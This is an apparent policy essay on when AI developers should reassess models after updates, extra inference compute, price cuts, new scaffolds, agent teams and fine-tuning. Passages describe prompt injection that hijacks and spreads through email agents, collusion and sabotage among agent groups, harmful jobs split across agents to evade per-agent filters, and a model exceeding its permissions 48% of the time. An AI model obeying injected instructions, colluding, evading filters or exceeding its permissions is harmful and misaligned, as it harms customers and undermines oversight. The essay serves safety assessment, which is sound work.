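Frequent releases are usually small, which creates a problem even for a developer with plenty of testers. Suppose M's developer orders a full assessment whenever a single update raises M's cyber score by more than 3 percentage points. Ten updates that each raise the score by 2 points would raise it by 20 in total without triggering a full assessment.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 200 | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the March version |
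|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 (40%) | | |
| Update 1 | 84 (42%) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Update 2 | 88 (44%) | 2 points | 4 points |
| Update 5 | 100 (50%) | 2 points | 10 points |
| Update 10 | 120 (60%) | 2 points | 20 points |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, no update exceeds the limit, and M gains 20 points without a full assessment. If it compares each version with the March reference version, the second update exceeds the limit.

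These figures assume exact measurement. In the June example, which compared 200 tasks one by one, the standard error was about 2.6 points, so even an update with no effect would appear to exceed a 3-point limit about one time in eight. Comparing each version with March also makes the rise easier to distinguish from noise, because the rise grows with every update while the error stays roughly the same. By the fifth update, the rise since March is nearly four standard errors, while the rise from the previous version is still only 2 points, with roughly the same error.

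Only a full assessment should reset the reference version. Otherwise, small rises would again add up without triggering an assessment. With one update every four weeks, a 3-point limit leads to a full assessment every eight weeks, which one team can handle if each assessment takes six weeks. A 5-point limit leads to one every 12 weeks. Because a higher limit means fewer assessments, a busy developer has another reason to set a high one.

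### The dispute over calendar-based reports

A developer can also avoid a backlog of assessments by doing its main risk analysis on a regular schedule. Anthropic has done this since February 2026 with its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months.

Supporters argue that this produces a better analysis. Williams and Freund point out that a Risk Report goes further than a system card because it assesses both the overall risk from the company's models and the risk they add to what competitors' models already pose. It also explains why the company decided to proceed and can cover models used only inside the company. The two knew of no other frontier developer that did this in a structured way. The first report was 104 pages long, and a company would struggle to produce one like it every 29 days.

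The other argument for a fixed schedule is about incentives. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had reached the next capability threshold could require expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to make that finding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, thinks it's an advantage that a Risk Report doesn't automatically block anything, because the people writing it can be more candid.

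In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays Karnofsky's view but is much less happy with the policy as a whole. He objects that nothing in it stops a release and that outside reviews may come too late to matter. He also thought three to six months was a long time when models came out every two months. Anthropic has since sped up, releasing models on five dates in the three months after its August 2026 Risk Report.

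thezvi softened his criticism of the timing once he understood that Anthropic would also compare a new model with the last report when releasing it. This does answer much of the objection for a large advance. But the current policy requires a separate analysis only for a "significantly more capable" model, so a more modest one can wait for the next Risk Report. Since a report may leave out models released in the 30 days before publication, the wait could be about seven months. Such a model still gets a system card, so customers would not be left with nothing.

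Self-reporting is another weakness. Williams and Freund note that the policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions, so Anthropic largely assesses its own work. They still came to view the new policy more favourably, mainly because it added transparency. A release-by-release system would have the same weakness if the company ran all the tests itself.

Calendar reports seem well justified as long as they supplement a firm rule for releases. They give a developer a regular occasion to review old models and accumulated changes that it wouldn't examine for any single release, but they are too slow to be the only check. Suppose M's developer relied on a report every 26 weeks and released its 2-point updates every four. Six updates would come out before the next report, and M would by then be solving 104 of its 200 tasks, more than the 100 that its safety justification allows.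 Under the 3-point limit, measured from the last full assessment, the developer would have had to stop and reassess M after eight weeks.

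## More computing time for the same model

The updates in the last two sections changed M's weights, but M can also become more capable with the weights it had in March if it can use more inference compute on each task. The developer can allow this by raising M's computing limit, and customers can sometimes get the same effect on their own.

### How extra computing helps, and who controls it

Testers usually measure inference compute by the number of tokens a model reads and writes during a task. A model that reasons for longer before it answers can check its steps and abandon a bad idea. On a long task, such as breaking into a network, a bigger token budget lets it run more commands and recover from more mistakes. A longer context lets the model take more text into account at once, including more of its earlier work. Someone can also run the model many times on the same task and keep the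 best result.

The developer sets the maximum context and reply lengths, the range of "reasoning effort" levels, the default level and the price. For example, OpenAI introduced an "Extra High" effort level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for customers who could wait longer for a better answer. Customers choose settings within these limits and decide how many attempts to pay for. If the developer has published the weights, whoever runs the model controls all the settings.

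The number of tokens is an imperfect measure, because some models need fewer tokens than others to achieve the same result. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to reach the same score. The same token limit can therefore restrict one model more than another.

### Scores at different budgets

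Until late 2025, testers could often ignore the token budget, because many models soon stopped making progress however long they ran. But *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cyber tasks. When AISI raised its limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

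AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is less certain and may be an extrapolation, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave the length of the longest task in the set as 12 hours. AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for some tests because it makes models easier to compare over time, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

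*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and reanalysed AISI's cyber results. The table also includes METR's November 2025 result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks.

| Test | Lower and higher token budgets | Gain from the higher budget | Still rising at the higher budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
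| AISI's cyber tasks | 2.5 million and 50 million | Horizon of about 14 hours instead of 2 | Yes, for all ten models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 points | For one or two of six models |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 points | Yes, for all six models |
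| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 points | For some models |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 points | No |
| METR's software tasks | 5 million and 32 million | Modest | Hardly |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. The two gains in software work are small partly because the comparison starts from the large budgets testers already use there. HealthBench scores stopped rising within an ordinary budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

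METR's result is the best evidence against a general rule that more tokens mean more capability. METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from larger token budgets. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is now a year old, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets.

On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average with up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was still improving at that limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, the newer version levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high average that fell short of all 32 steps. A test at 10 million tokens would not have shown the early version's result or the newer version's plateau.

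MIRI, a research institute, is more sceptical about inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, it argues that inference compute brings diminishing returns and that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. Diminishing returns are well supported, but they don't rule out large further gains. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), an open model with 32 billion parameters answered 37.8% of mathematics problems correctly with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. Each extra token added less, but the second doubling still added 7.3 points, nearly as much as the first. Where tokens are cheap, a developer or an attacker can afford many doublings.

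### Many attempts at the same task

Suppose that M solves one hard task in only 2% of attempts. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and *n* is the number of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. M's developer could easily overlook this ability. If the developer gave M five attempts at the task, as McFadyen and colleagues did with their models, M would fail all five about 90% of the time.

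The calculation requires the attempts to be independent. Often they aren't, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will lack it every time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An average score can hide this pattern. Suppose M averages 2% across 100 hard tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it would solve about 87 of them given 100 attempts at each. If it has a 20% chance on ten tasks and no chance on the other 90, it would solve only ten with the same number of attempts. The developer has to examine the results task by task to tell these cases apart.

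Real attacks can also break the condition because a failed attempt may alert a network's defenders, who then make the next attempt harder. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so repeated attempts probably work better there than against a well-defended company.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. This is often easy in cyber work, because the attacker can see whether a program opens the locked server. It is much harder for a novice with 100 sets of instructions for a laboratory procedure, who may have to try each one to find out which works. In a 2024 study of repeated sampling cited by METR (2026), Brown and colleagues found that in fields without an automatic way to check answers, common methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

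McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such checking on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit more answers raised their success rate by 25.2 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when the testers didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user without an answer key, because the testers gave credit if any of the answers was correct, while the user would have to pick the right one.

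When both conditions hold, repeated attempts can continue to improve the best result after a single long attempt has stalled. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by METR researcher joelbkr, describes machine-learning tasks in which models had access to their score as they worked. Single attempts typically levelled off, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew, although METR staff had expected it to level off too.

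Short attempts can't always replace a long one, though. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred separate 10-million-token attempts would probably all have failed, unless extra software carried progress from one to the next. Limiting the length of each attempt therefore gives some protection on long tasks, but very little on short ones.

### Price cuts

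A lower price gives customers more computing for the same money, just as a higher limit can. METR (2026) describes a way to measure this, the average cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. Suppose an attempt at M's hard task costs $10, about the average for AISI's cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. At a 2% success rate, a success costs $500 on average. If M's developer cuts its prices by 80%, the average falls to $100. Someone with $500 could afford 250 attempts instead of 50, and the chance of at least one success would rise from 64% to 99%.

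Developers do make price cuts this large. Three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI cut its price by about 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). In August it cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $30 to $20 for at least three months, according to a thread by VeitB (2026) on OpenAI's developer forum, *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*. Sol's cut may have mattered more for safety, despite being smaller, because Sol was the strongest model in the family. Google halved the input price of Gemini 3.6 Flash within weeks of its launch, and Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A cancelled rise also matters if the developer's risk assessment assumed the higher price.

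For subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee, a larger usage allowance has the same effect as a price cut. OpenAI left its main subscription allowances unchanged when it made Sol cheaper. Faster service can also help an attacker who is short of time rather than money.

The EU code names additional inference compute as a possible ground for a full assessment. Its examples don't include price cuts, and a developer's pricing staff may not think of a price cut as a safety decision. M's developer could therefore require the safety team to check every price change before it takes effect.

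### A procedure for M

M's developer can turn these findings into a routine:

1. Before release, it tests M at several budgets, up to the highest setting it will sell, and gives M repeated attempts at the hardest tasks. It should tell M how large the budget is, because METR (2026) points out that the best strategy for a day's work may differ from the best one for a week's.
2. It checks whether the score is still rising at the highest budget.
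3. It records the test conditions in the safety justification: the effort level, the tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, any feedback M received, and the price and default setting at the time.
4. It tests M again before the limit, default or price moves past what the justification covers.

For the second step, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the highest budget with the score at half that budget, and convert the difference into a gain per tenfold increase. They count anything under 1 point as weak growth. M solved 40% of its 200 tasks at the March limit. If it had solved 37% with half as many tokens, the gain would be

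(40 − 37) / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 10 points per tenfold increase.

If that trend continued, raising the limit tenfold would bring M to 50%, or 100 tasks, the most its safety justification allows. The developer would then have good reason to run the tests at the new limit before offering it. The estimate can't replace those tests, because performance might rise faster or slower than the trend.

If the developer makes M's highest setting the default, many more people will use M at that setting, including people who never change a setting. This doesn't increase what M can do if the developer has already tested it at that setting. But if the safety justification assumed that few customers would use the highest setting, the developer has to revisit that justification.

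A price cut may not require new tests. M performs the same with a given number of tokens whatever they cost. If the price falls to one fifth, the same money buys five times as many tokens, and the developer can look up M's score at that number. It needs new runs only if the first tests didn't go that high. This is a good reason to test M with many more tokens than ordinary customers can afford at first.

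The tests themselves need not be expensive. Five attempts at each of M's 200 tasks would cost $10,000 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, or 1% of the invented price of a full reassessment. Longer tasks are harder to fit into the budget and schedule. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which models rebuild whole programs, included one attempt that cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. An attempt that long would take up most of the four weeks between M's releases. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, but for now a developer that can't afford the long runs should treat its result as a minimum.

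Recording the budget would also fit what companies already do. OpenAI says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model may no longer hold, and these could include a token budget and a price. Publishing these figures would help outsiders, since a low score means little to a reader who doesn't know when the testers stopped.

### Attackers who can spend more

A determined attacker can spend more on computing than developers do in almost any test. If M's developer tests at $10 per attempt, a criminal group might spend $10,000 and a government far more. Recording the test budget may therefore seem pointless, since the most dangerous users can exceed it.

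The cost still limits how many people can carry out an attack, since far more people could raise $500 than $500,000. Each further gain in ability also costs more than the last. If M gains 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, going from 40% to 70% takes 1,000 times the budget, so an attempt that cost $10 would cost $10,000. If M runs only on its developer's servers, the developer also has a chance to notice a customer who buys that much computing for suspicious work.

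This reply is strongest for crimes such as extortion, where the total harm depends largely on how many people can attempt them. It is weaker when a single success could kill thousands of people, because one well-funded group could be enough. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish high-budget results, which show what well-resourced users could achieve, from low-budget results, which show what everyone else could. M's developer needs both kinds of results, and for the most serious risks it should not rely on cost alone.

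An attacker will also compare the model's price with the cost of hiring people. In Epoch AI's test, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program almost perfectly for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, which would make the comparison too favourable to the model. Even so, a budget that seems high for a test can be far below the cost of skilled labour.

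Defenders cannot necessarily keep up by spending more themselves. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that models solved more attack tasks as their budgets grew, but the most expensive runs on a test of investigating attacks did not reliably do better. The extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the important clue. These were only two benchmarks, but they suggest that cheaper computing might help attackers more than defenders.

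Any protection that comes from cost also shrinks as prices fall. An attack with M that costs $50,000 today would cost $400 after three successive price cuts of 80%, even if M's developer never changed the weights.

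## New tools, scaffolds and teams of agents

Extra computing time lets M work longer with the programs it already has, while a new tool changes what it can do in that time. In March, M ran as a single instance in a simple loop and could execute code. Its developer now wants to add web browsing, computer control, access to customers' accounts and software that divides work among several copies of M.

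### Ability and reach

A new tool can increase M's ability, so that M solves tasks it couldn't solve before. It can also increase M's reach, so that M can affect more people and systems with the ability it already had. Code execution in a sealed environment mainly adds ability, because M can test a program instead of guessing whether it works. Access to a customer's email mainly adds reach. A browser adds both, since M can look up a newly published software flaw and can also read pages that an attacker has written. Control of a computer, where M sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, also adds both.

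Capability tests largely miss changes in reach. M would still solve 80 of its 200 cyber tasks after gaining access to a million mailboxes. But suppose an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in an email, a trick called prompt injection, and M obeys them once in 1,000 tries. If a million customers each receive one such email, about 1,000 of their agents will obey. An agent that can only read mail might give its owner a misleading summary. One that can send mail could forward private messages, and one with a saved bank card could spend money.

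The right to send mail also lets an attack spread. If a hijacked agent forwards the email to *k* other customers' agents, and each obeys with probability *p*, the attack grows when

*k* × *p* > 1.

If each hijacked agent sends the attack to 50 others and 0.1% of attempts succeed, each hijacks 0.05 others on average and the attack dies out. If 3% succeed, each hijacks 1.5 others on average and the attack grows.

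### The same weights in different scaffolds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as tools, better prompts and scaffolds in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Those figures describe models now long out of date, but scaffolds still make a large difference to some of the newest ones.

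ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Models score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model needed a special test setup to reach that score. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

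*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, compares the two scaffolds in more detail for the model's predecessor. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of dropping the beginning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
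|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapted scaffold than at the highest setting with the standard scaffold. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because the adapted scaffold used 49% fewer tokens on the games the model solved with both.

An older model had shown the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the scaffold stopped discarding the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool, already used both settings, so the lower score understated what those products could do.

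These results come from tests of memory for earlier events in a puzzle game, and other tasks may depend less on the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions that call for web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was tested with three scaffolds: a simple loop, one that wrote a full plan first, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. GPT-5.5's varied by 6. Some of the difference may be due to the tools, because the simple loop searched the web differently. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

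METR (2026) found no clear gain on long software tasks from using Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, instead of METR's own general scaffolds. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat a simple loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Both products are designed for a person to check in from time to time, which may have put them at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) also found no significant difference between three scaffolds on 65 tasks, while changing the model made a difference of up to 12.7 points.

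Evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives some support for the idea. On a well-known programming benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2% to 77.6%. But Starace, who had predicted the same trend, found that the strongest Claude model gained the most on the harder questions. It seems more likely that a scaffold matters when it withholds something the model needs, such as the model's own earlier reasoning, and matters little once the model has what it needs or is close to a perfect score.

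Changing the scaffold can also distort the comparison between two versions of a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though the scores came from different scaffolds. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Developers often change the model and the scaffold at the same time, as OpenAI did when it updated the Codex scaffold alongside GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. M's developer should test new weights in the March scaffold to see the effect of the training, and in the new scaffold to see what customers will get.

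Small tests are of little use for measuring the effect of a new scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted one model's result by up to 4 tasks out of 15, but chance alone could account for about 2.

### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts for other agents to search at the same time. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with the cheaper Sonnet 4 doing the searches, beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. These teams of agents typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may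 therefore have come from extra computing.

Researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents given the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Compared with a single agent, team results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis that divides into separate parts to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts.

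Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that teams of agents did 28 points worse on average than a single agent in simulated customer service. Even with no limit on tokens, the teams at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times its usual spending. The teams did worse partly because of their design, in which the planning agent never saw the tool descriptions.

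Equal budgets are less suitable for a safety test than for an engineer deciding how to spend money, because an attacker can pay for the extra tokens. M's developer should therefore give a team a larger budget and choose some tasks that divide well. Searching a large program for flaws probably divides well, since each copy of M can take a different file, while breaking into a network step by step probably doesn't.

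Teams also save time. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). An earlier effort with dozens of agents took 11 days, but it used a different model and different software, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from team size. In a cyberattack, that speed could leave defenders hours instead of days to repair a flaw.

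Groups of agents can fail in ways that a test of one agent can't show. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and poor coordination in experiments with groups of Claude agents. A team also makes misuse harder to spot, because each agent's part of a harmful job may look harmless to a filter that checks the agents separately.

### Scaffolds that the developer doesn't build

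Customers who use M through its API can build whatever software they like around it. The developer sees the text that goes in and out of M, but not the customer's program or what it does with M's answers. If the developer has published the weights, people can run M on their own computers, where the developer can't see even the text.

People start putting a model into new scaffolds as soon as it is released. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes the makers of Devin, a programming agent, who were adding the model to their own scaffold on launch day. Models can also build tools for themselves. When ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in an outside scaffold that let it run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. A developer that allows code execution can't list in advance every tool the model will have.

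An assessment can easily depend on assumptions about other people's software. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 partly because the new model's affordances had not changed in any way critical to the risk. But an outside company could change those affordances the next week without telling OpenAI or METR.

M's developer can track some of this. It can rerun its cyber tasks in the most popular public scaffolds, say once a month, and look in its API traffic for unfamiliar tool descriptions or hundreds of copies of M working on one job. It could also require customers with access to less restricted versions to describe their scaffolds. None of these measures would reveal a private scaffold that a criminal group runs through many small accounts, so the March assessment has to allow for software that the developer will never see.

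### How large an allowance to make

The developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing M in a stronger scaffold than any on sale. That scaffold might keep M's full reasoning, run several copies of M, let M check its own work and include the best ideas from public scaffolds. Building it takes skilled labour. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models. With a new version every four weeks, M's developer couldn't build a new scaffold each time, but it could reuse most of the old one and adjust it.

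Even the best scaffold misses tasks that the model can do. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 programming problems. The best one solved 147, but at least one of the five solved 184, or 12 percentage points more. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Each scaffold therefore solved 6 that the other missed, and together they solved 38, or 15 points more than either alone. Some of this is luck, since repeating a test in the same scaffold also changes which tasks a model solves. On the other hand, someone may invent a scaffold better than any tested.

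The evidence therefore suggests an allowance of about 15 percentage points above the best of several good scaffolds, or about 30 if the developer has tried only one simple scaffold. The 30-point figure comes from gaps of 28 points for Opus 4.7 and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would have been too small for GPT-6 Astra, which had a gap of 37. Both allowances are rough, because none of these studies measured dangerous skills and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't score the share of tasks solved.

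M's developer tested only a simple loop in March. Suppose it believes that M would become dangerous if it could solve 130 of the 200 tasks. M solved 80, and an allowance of 30 percentage points adds 60 tasks, for a total of 140. This is above 130, so the March result does not support the release. If the developer had tried several stronger scaffolds and M had solved 92 tasks with the best of them, an allowance of 15 percentage points would have brought the total to 122, which is below 130. M solved 110 tasks with the free scaffold that appeared in June. That result would have been within the allowance, and the decision to release M could have stood.

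### A rule for product teams

A product team can decide which tests a new feature needs by asking two questions:

1. Could the feature help M complete a harmful task that it couldn't complete before, for instance by giving it information, memory, feedback or more copies of itself? If so, M needs a capability test.
2. Does the feature let M see private data, read text from strangers, or act on more people, accounts or machines with less human checking? If so, M needs a safeguard test.

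Both tests work as they do for a weight update, but with the new feature switched on.

| New feature | More ability? | More reach? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a customer's calendar | Hardly | Yes | Safeguard |
| Acting without the customer's approval | Hardly | Yes | Safeguard |
| Running code in a sealed environment | Yes | No | Capability |
| Keeping earlier reasoning in memory | Yes | No | Capability |
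| Browsing the web | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Controlling a computer | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Coordinating many copies | Yes | Yes | Both |

If the answer to either question is unclear, the team should run the test. One run through M's 200 cyber tasks costs only about $2,000, so the team has little reason to argue for long about whether a feature adds ability.

The team should also test M with all its tools switched on. Five tools can form 32 combinations, counting the one with no tools, and a browser that seems harmless alone may matter more once M can also run code. If the score rises, the team can remove tools one at a time to find out why. The team should fully reassess M if the score exceeds the limit in the safety justification or if it can't repair a safeguard failure.

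### A personal agent that sends email and makes purchases

Suppose M's developer sells a personal agent that reads customers' mail and drafts replies. In July, the product team wants to let the agent send the replies and buy things.

The new feature that lets M send email needs a safeguard test. M could already write a convincing message for a customer to copy and send. Now M can send thousands of messages itself and answer the replies, which would be useful to a fraudster even though the messages are no more persuasive than before.

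If M can make purchases, the tests it needs depend on which sellers it can pay. If it can buy only from a list of ordinary retailers, a safeguard test is enough. If it can pay anyone, it could rent a server, subscribe to another AI model or order laboratory supplies. It could then buy the tools that its developer chose to leave out, so it needs a capability test as well. The testers could give M a budget of $500 and see whether it solves more of its 200 tasks.

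The safeguard test should include emails and shop pages with hidden instructions. As with jailbreaks, even 3,000 failed attempts and no successes would be consistent with a success rate of nearly one in 1,000, or about 1,000 successes for every million malicious emails. The developer should also limit the damage from each successful attack. With a cap of $50 per customer, 1,000 successes would cost customers at most $50,000.

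M might also exceed its instructions without any attacker. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. M's testers could ask it to buy a sold-out item at a fixed price and check whether it overspends or uses a seller the customer has ruled out.

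The testers should look at whole jobs as well as single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that tests meant for shorter tasks missed unwanted behaviour in a model that worked for long periods, partly because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence did not. A hundred purchases of $40 would each pass a $50 limit on single payments, so the limit has to cover total spending. Some customers will approve every request without reading it, so the tests should include a simulated customer who does this.

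If M passes, the restricted version probably doesn't need a full reassessment, because the likely harm is ordinary fraud and a full reassessment is mainly for severe harm. The open version needs one if its purchases take M past the limit of 100 tasks. If the team later raises the spending cap or stops asking customers to confirm payments, it would have to repeat the safeguard test, even though M would have no new tools.

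## Letting customers fine-tune the model

Unlike adding tools, fine-tuning changes M's weights. If M's developer lets customers fine-tune M, each customer gets its own version of the weights, and the developer could soon be running hundreds of versions that it has never fully assessed. OpenAI's framework lists fine-tuning access among the changes that can require a new assessment. How much testing the developer needs to do depends on what customers can change.

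### What customers control

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to answer the same way. A few examples can be enough. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. Google's customers can also choose how many times the model goes through the examples and how strongly each step changes the weights.

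In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a rule for scoring answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the process:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The service adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The service repeats this until it runs out of prompts or the customer stops it.

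Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes graders that can compare an answer with a reference text, get a score from another AI model, or run a program the customer has written.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy good answers that the customer supplies, so it mostly teaches the model things a person or another model can already do. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer only has to recognise a good answer. That is easy for many cyber tasks, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Customers therefore seem more likely to use reinforcement fine-tuning to train M to do things they can't do themselves.

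If M runs on its developer's servers, the developer still decides which versions customers can train, and it can filter their inputs and outputs. If the developer publishes M's weights, it loses both kinds of control.

### Which models customers can fine-tune in late 2026

Companies mostly keep their strongest closed models out of their public fine-tuning services. OpenAI is closing its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access on 7 May 2026, and organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, but only on older models, such as GPT-4.1. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, which it planned to shut down on 23 October.

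*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions better. OpenAI didn't give safety as its reason for the shutdown.

Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to customers it invites. Google lets customers fine-tune more recent models. According to Google Cloud, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, 11 weeks after the model's release. It is also available for three older Flash models. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google had not announced any fine-tuning for Gemini 4 in its release notes up to 23 November.

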